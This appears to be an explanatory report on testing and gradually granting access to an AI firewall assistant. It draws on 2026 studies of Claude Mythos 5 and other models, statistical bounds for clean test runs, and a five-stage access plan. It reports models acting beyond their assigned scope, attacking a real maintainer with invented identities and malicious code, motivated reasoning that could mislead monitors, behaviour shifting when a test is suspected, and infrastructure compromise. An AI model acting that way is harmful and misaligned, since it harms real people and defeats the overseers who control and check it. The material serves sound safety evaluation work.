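These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by leaving the intended scope. Also, nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior. Companies also give agents impossible tasks by accident, which makes this part of the test more realistic than AISI intended.

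AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. If it believed this, the incident might be weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

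The researchers started with the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code. They applied up to 16 edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

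After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

Facts about the target therefore had no visible effect, while an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, however, a clear statement that a package registry was real did stop Mythos 5 from publishing there. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. AISI put it in a summary that also contained contradictory statements, whereas an operator would normally state the scope in the prompt. A prohibition in the prompt might work more often than 22 times in 25, but the company shouldn't rely on it to protect a real system.

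The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI programming assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. A tendency to complete the task probably drove it, but they lacked the training data to confirm this. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it, because it makes the attack sound permissible.

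Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which seems a fair description of the invented identities, whatever the model believed about the maintainer.

### When a model suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to test whether the behaviour was more general. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers measured how often the model then tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

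| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
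| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might go further on a network with fewer obstacles, or if it were more capable. A company that counts only completed attacks would miss this, so it should also count how often the assistant starts preparing one.

Another reason the Opus 5.5 score is hard to interpret is that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved better because of improved training, because they suspected a test, or both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's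 paper concludes only that the researchers can't confidently attribute the better behavior to improved training.

GPT-6 Astra's output instead described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, which was correct. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. But it still acted outside its assigned scope, and Mythos 5 had described real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model's output describes the setting as a simulation.

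If the firewall assistant leaves a tempting password alone but its reasoning mentions that this looks like a test, the run shows little about how it would behave when it doesn't suspect one. The company should report such runs separately. It should also ask the assistant afterwards what it thought the exercise was for, because a model may not write down its suspicions. When the researchers asked Mythos 5, it said the exercise was a test of its conduct 45% of the time.

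The company can also remove clues that the agent is in a test. In the April 2026 experiment, AISI found that the OpenClaw assistant had worked out who was running its sandbox and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that discovers it is working for a testing organisation has good reason to suspect it is being tested. Consistent logs and ordinary-looking machine names help, but a capable model may still notice that something is missing. The next stages of access are partly a way to test the agent on real material.

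### Testing with and without production safeguards

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) used in the production version of ChatGPT.

This is a very large effect, given that only the software and text around the model changed. If the original rate were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would bring it down to 0.1%. However, OpenAI reports how large the drop can be, not the average. In one part of its technical report, OpenAI attributes the result to the harness and prompt of Codex, not ChatGPT's, and calls the experiments preliminary. The comparison was with the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. A production prompt could also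 change whether a model suspects it is being tested, so better instructions may not account for the whole drop.

OpenAI also tried its own automatic reviewer, which checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That is useful evidence about this incident, but an agent working under a live reviewer might try different actions.

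The company needs to test the assistant both with and without safeguards, to learn what to expect on an ordinary day and what the assistant might do if a filter fails or an instruction drops out of a long session. It can safely run the tests without safeguards only in a sandbox.

It also can't use OpenAI's hundredfold figure, because the firewall assistant has its own harness and prompt. The main test should use the exact version that will run in production, including the automatic reviewer, the step limit and the way the harness shortens long sessions. At least some of the runs should leave out any safeguard that exists only during testing, such as an engineer watching the screen.

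### What clean runs prove

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests don't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 production runs.

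The table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too high for very small tests. Its last column shows how often a test of each size would miss a problem as common as the one in AISI's runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing an 8.2% problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 65% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost zero |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

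A five-run pilot is therefore more likely to miss such a problem than to find it. Even at Mythos 5's rate of 21%, it would miss the problem about 31% of the time. The five other models AISI tested took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, the upper bound on any one model's rate is almost 30%.

Independence is a strong assumption. AISI's own runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Repeating the same scenarios causes a less obvious problem. If the company runs 10 scenarios 30 times each, it has 300 runs, but an assistant that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. A rough correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of runs as

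n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth only about 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to around 15%. New scenarios are therefore much more valuable than more repeats.

The assumption also fails if the agent changes, because each version may have a different failure rate. So only runs of the frozen version count towards n, and the count restarts when engineers repair a fault. Otherwise the company could keep fixing the assistant and discarding the failures until it had 300 successes to report.

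Even a perfectly calculated bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If the assistant misbehaved five times as often when it didn't suspect a test, a 1% bound in the sandbox would become 5% in production. Another 10,000 runs in the same sandbox would not reveal this, so the company needs evidence from conditions closer to real use.

### Five stages of access

The company can collect that evidence by gradually increasing the assistant's access. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for this assistant, but a company with more to lose should require more evidence.

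| Stage | What the assistant can do | Evidence needed to enter | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Synthetic data | Read invented logs and change the test firewall | Everything within its reach is expendable | It reaches anything outside the permitted list; the company stops the run |
| 2. Read-only copies | Search copies of real logs, with no firewall key | 300 clean, varied runs of the frozen version | A decoy key or real log entry appears somewhere else |
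| 3. Proposals without effect | Read current logs and suggest rules that nobody applies | Its reports on past incidents match what engineers found | It follows an instruction hidden in a log |
| 4. Approved changes | Change the firewall when an engineer agrees | 300 varied proposals with no harmful one, and a rehearsed way to undo a rule | A harmful rule goes live, or engineers approve a planted bad one |
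| 5. Narrow unattended changes | Add short-lived blocks within fixed limits | 1,000 varied proposals in a row that needed no correction | A customer loses access, or the model or harness changes |

At stage two the assistant works on copies of real logs, so it can't alter or overload the live log store. It has still left the sandbox, because real logs aren't expendable. Its prompts also send log entries to the model's supplier, so the company must decide whether to accept that disclosure. Logs from old incidents are especially useful because engineers already know what happened. If the assistant does much worse on them than on the invented logs, the invented logs were too easy, and the company should improve them before relying on them again.

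Stage three tests the assistant on current events without letting it affect them. Ordinary software can compare each proposed rule with the day's traffic and count the customers the rule would have cut off. Engineers should decide what they would do before they see the proposal, or they may simply agree with it. Collecting 300 proposals at 20 a day would take 15 days, but 20 proposals about a single attack are not 20 independent tests. The assistant also never sees how an attacker responds to a block, so this stage can't test what it would do next.

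At stage four, the assistant can reach production, and the company should also test whether its engineers catch bad proposals, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The company can occasionally plant a clearly wrong proposal that the software will discard even if an engineer approves it. If engineers approve several of these, the company shouldn't rely on their approval to stop the assistant's own bad proposals.

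The company also has to count rejected proposals against the assistant. If it looked only at approved changes, a clean record might just mean that the engineers had caught the assistant's mistakes, and they no longer check its changes at stage five.

By then the firewall's management service, rather than the prompt, should enforce the limits. The assistant might be allowed to block only addresses that the server recorded as the source of failed logins, for an hour at a time and no more than five at once. It would still need approval to block the payment provider, delete a rule or unblock an address, however good its record was.

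After 1,000 proposals without an error, the upper bound on the assistant's error rate is 0.3%. At 20 blocks a day, or 600 a month, that allows up to about two wrong blocks a month. Halving the bound would take another 1,000 error-free proposals, or 50 days, whereas changing one setting would halve the length of every block. Once an assistant has a good record, tightening the limits on the damage it can do is usually an easier way to reduce risk than gathering more evidence that damage is rare.

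### Stepping back

Before the assistant starts work, the company should decide what would make it reduce the assistant's access, because people will defend an assistant they find useful. OpenAI's rule of pausing a run unless staff can dismiss a severe alert is a good model. For the firewall assistant, the person on call could withdraw the firewall key at once and investigate afterwards. If it was a false alarm, the assistant gets the key back. If the problem was real, any repair creates a new version, which returns to stage one for testing.

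Increasing an assistant's access should be harder than reducing it. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The company deploying the assistant could let any on-call engineer reduce its access, but require a named manager to review the evidence before increasing it. OpenAI warns that several small, unrelated network changes can together open a security gap. Engineers should therefore recheck what the assistant can reach after the network changes, even if the assistant has not changed.

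National cyber agencies have also responded to more capable AI in 2026. AISI refers organisations to a joint call for action by the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) and to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on preparing for AI's growing cyber abilities. It also advises them to get the security basics right and check outside code carefully, and recommends Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that covers basics such as firewalls and user access.

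These precautions mainly protect a company from attackers, so the company still needs the stages as well. Good control of user access limits the damage that an intruder or a misbehaving assistant can do, but a certificate doesn't show that a particular agent is ready for a firewall key. The advice on outside code applies directly to stage four, where an engineer should check the assistant's proposed rule as carefully as a stranger's contribution. The maintainer in July kept Mythos 5's code out of the project through this kind of check.
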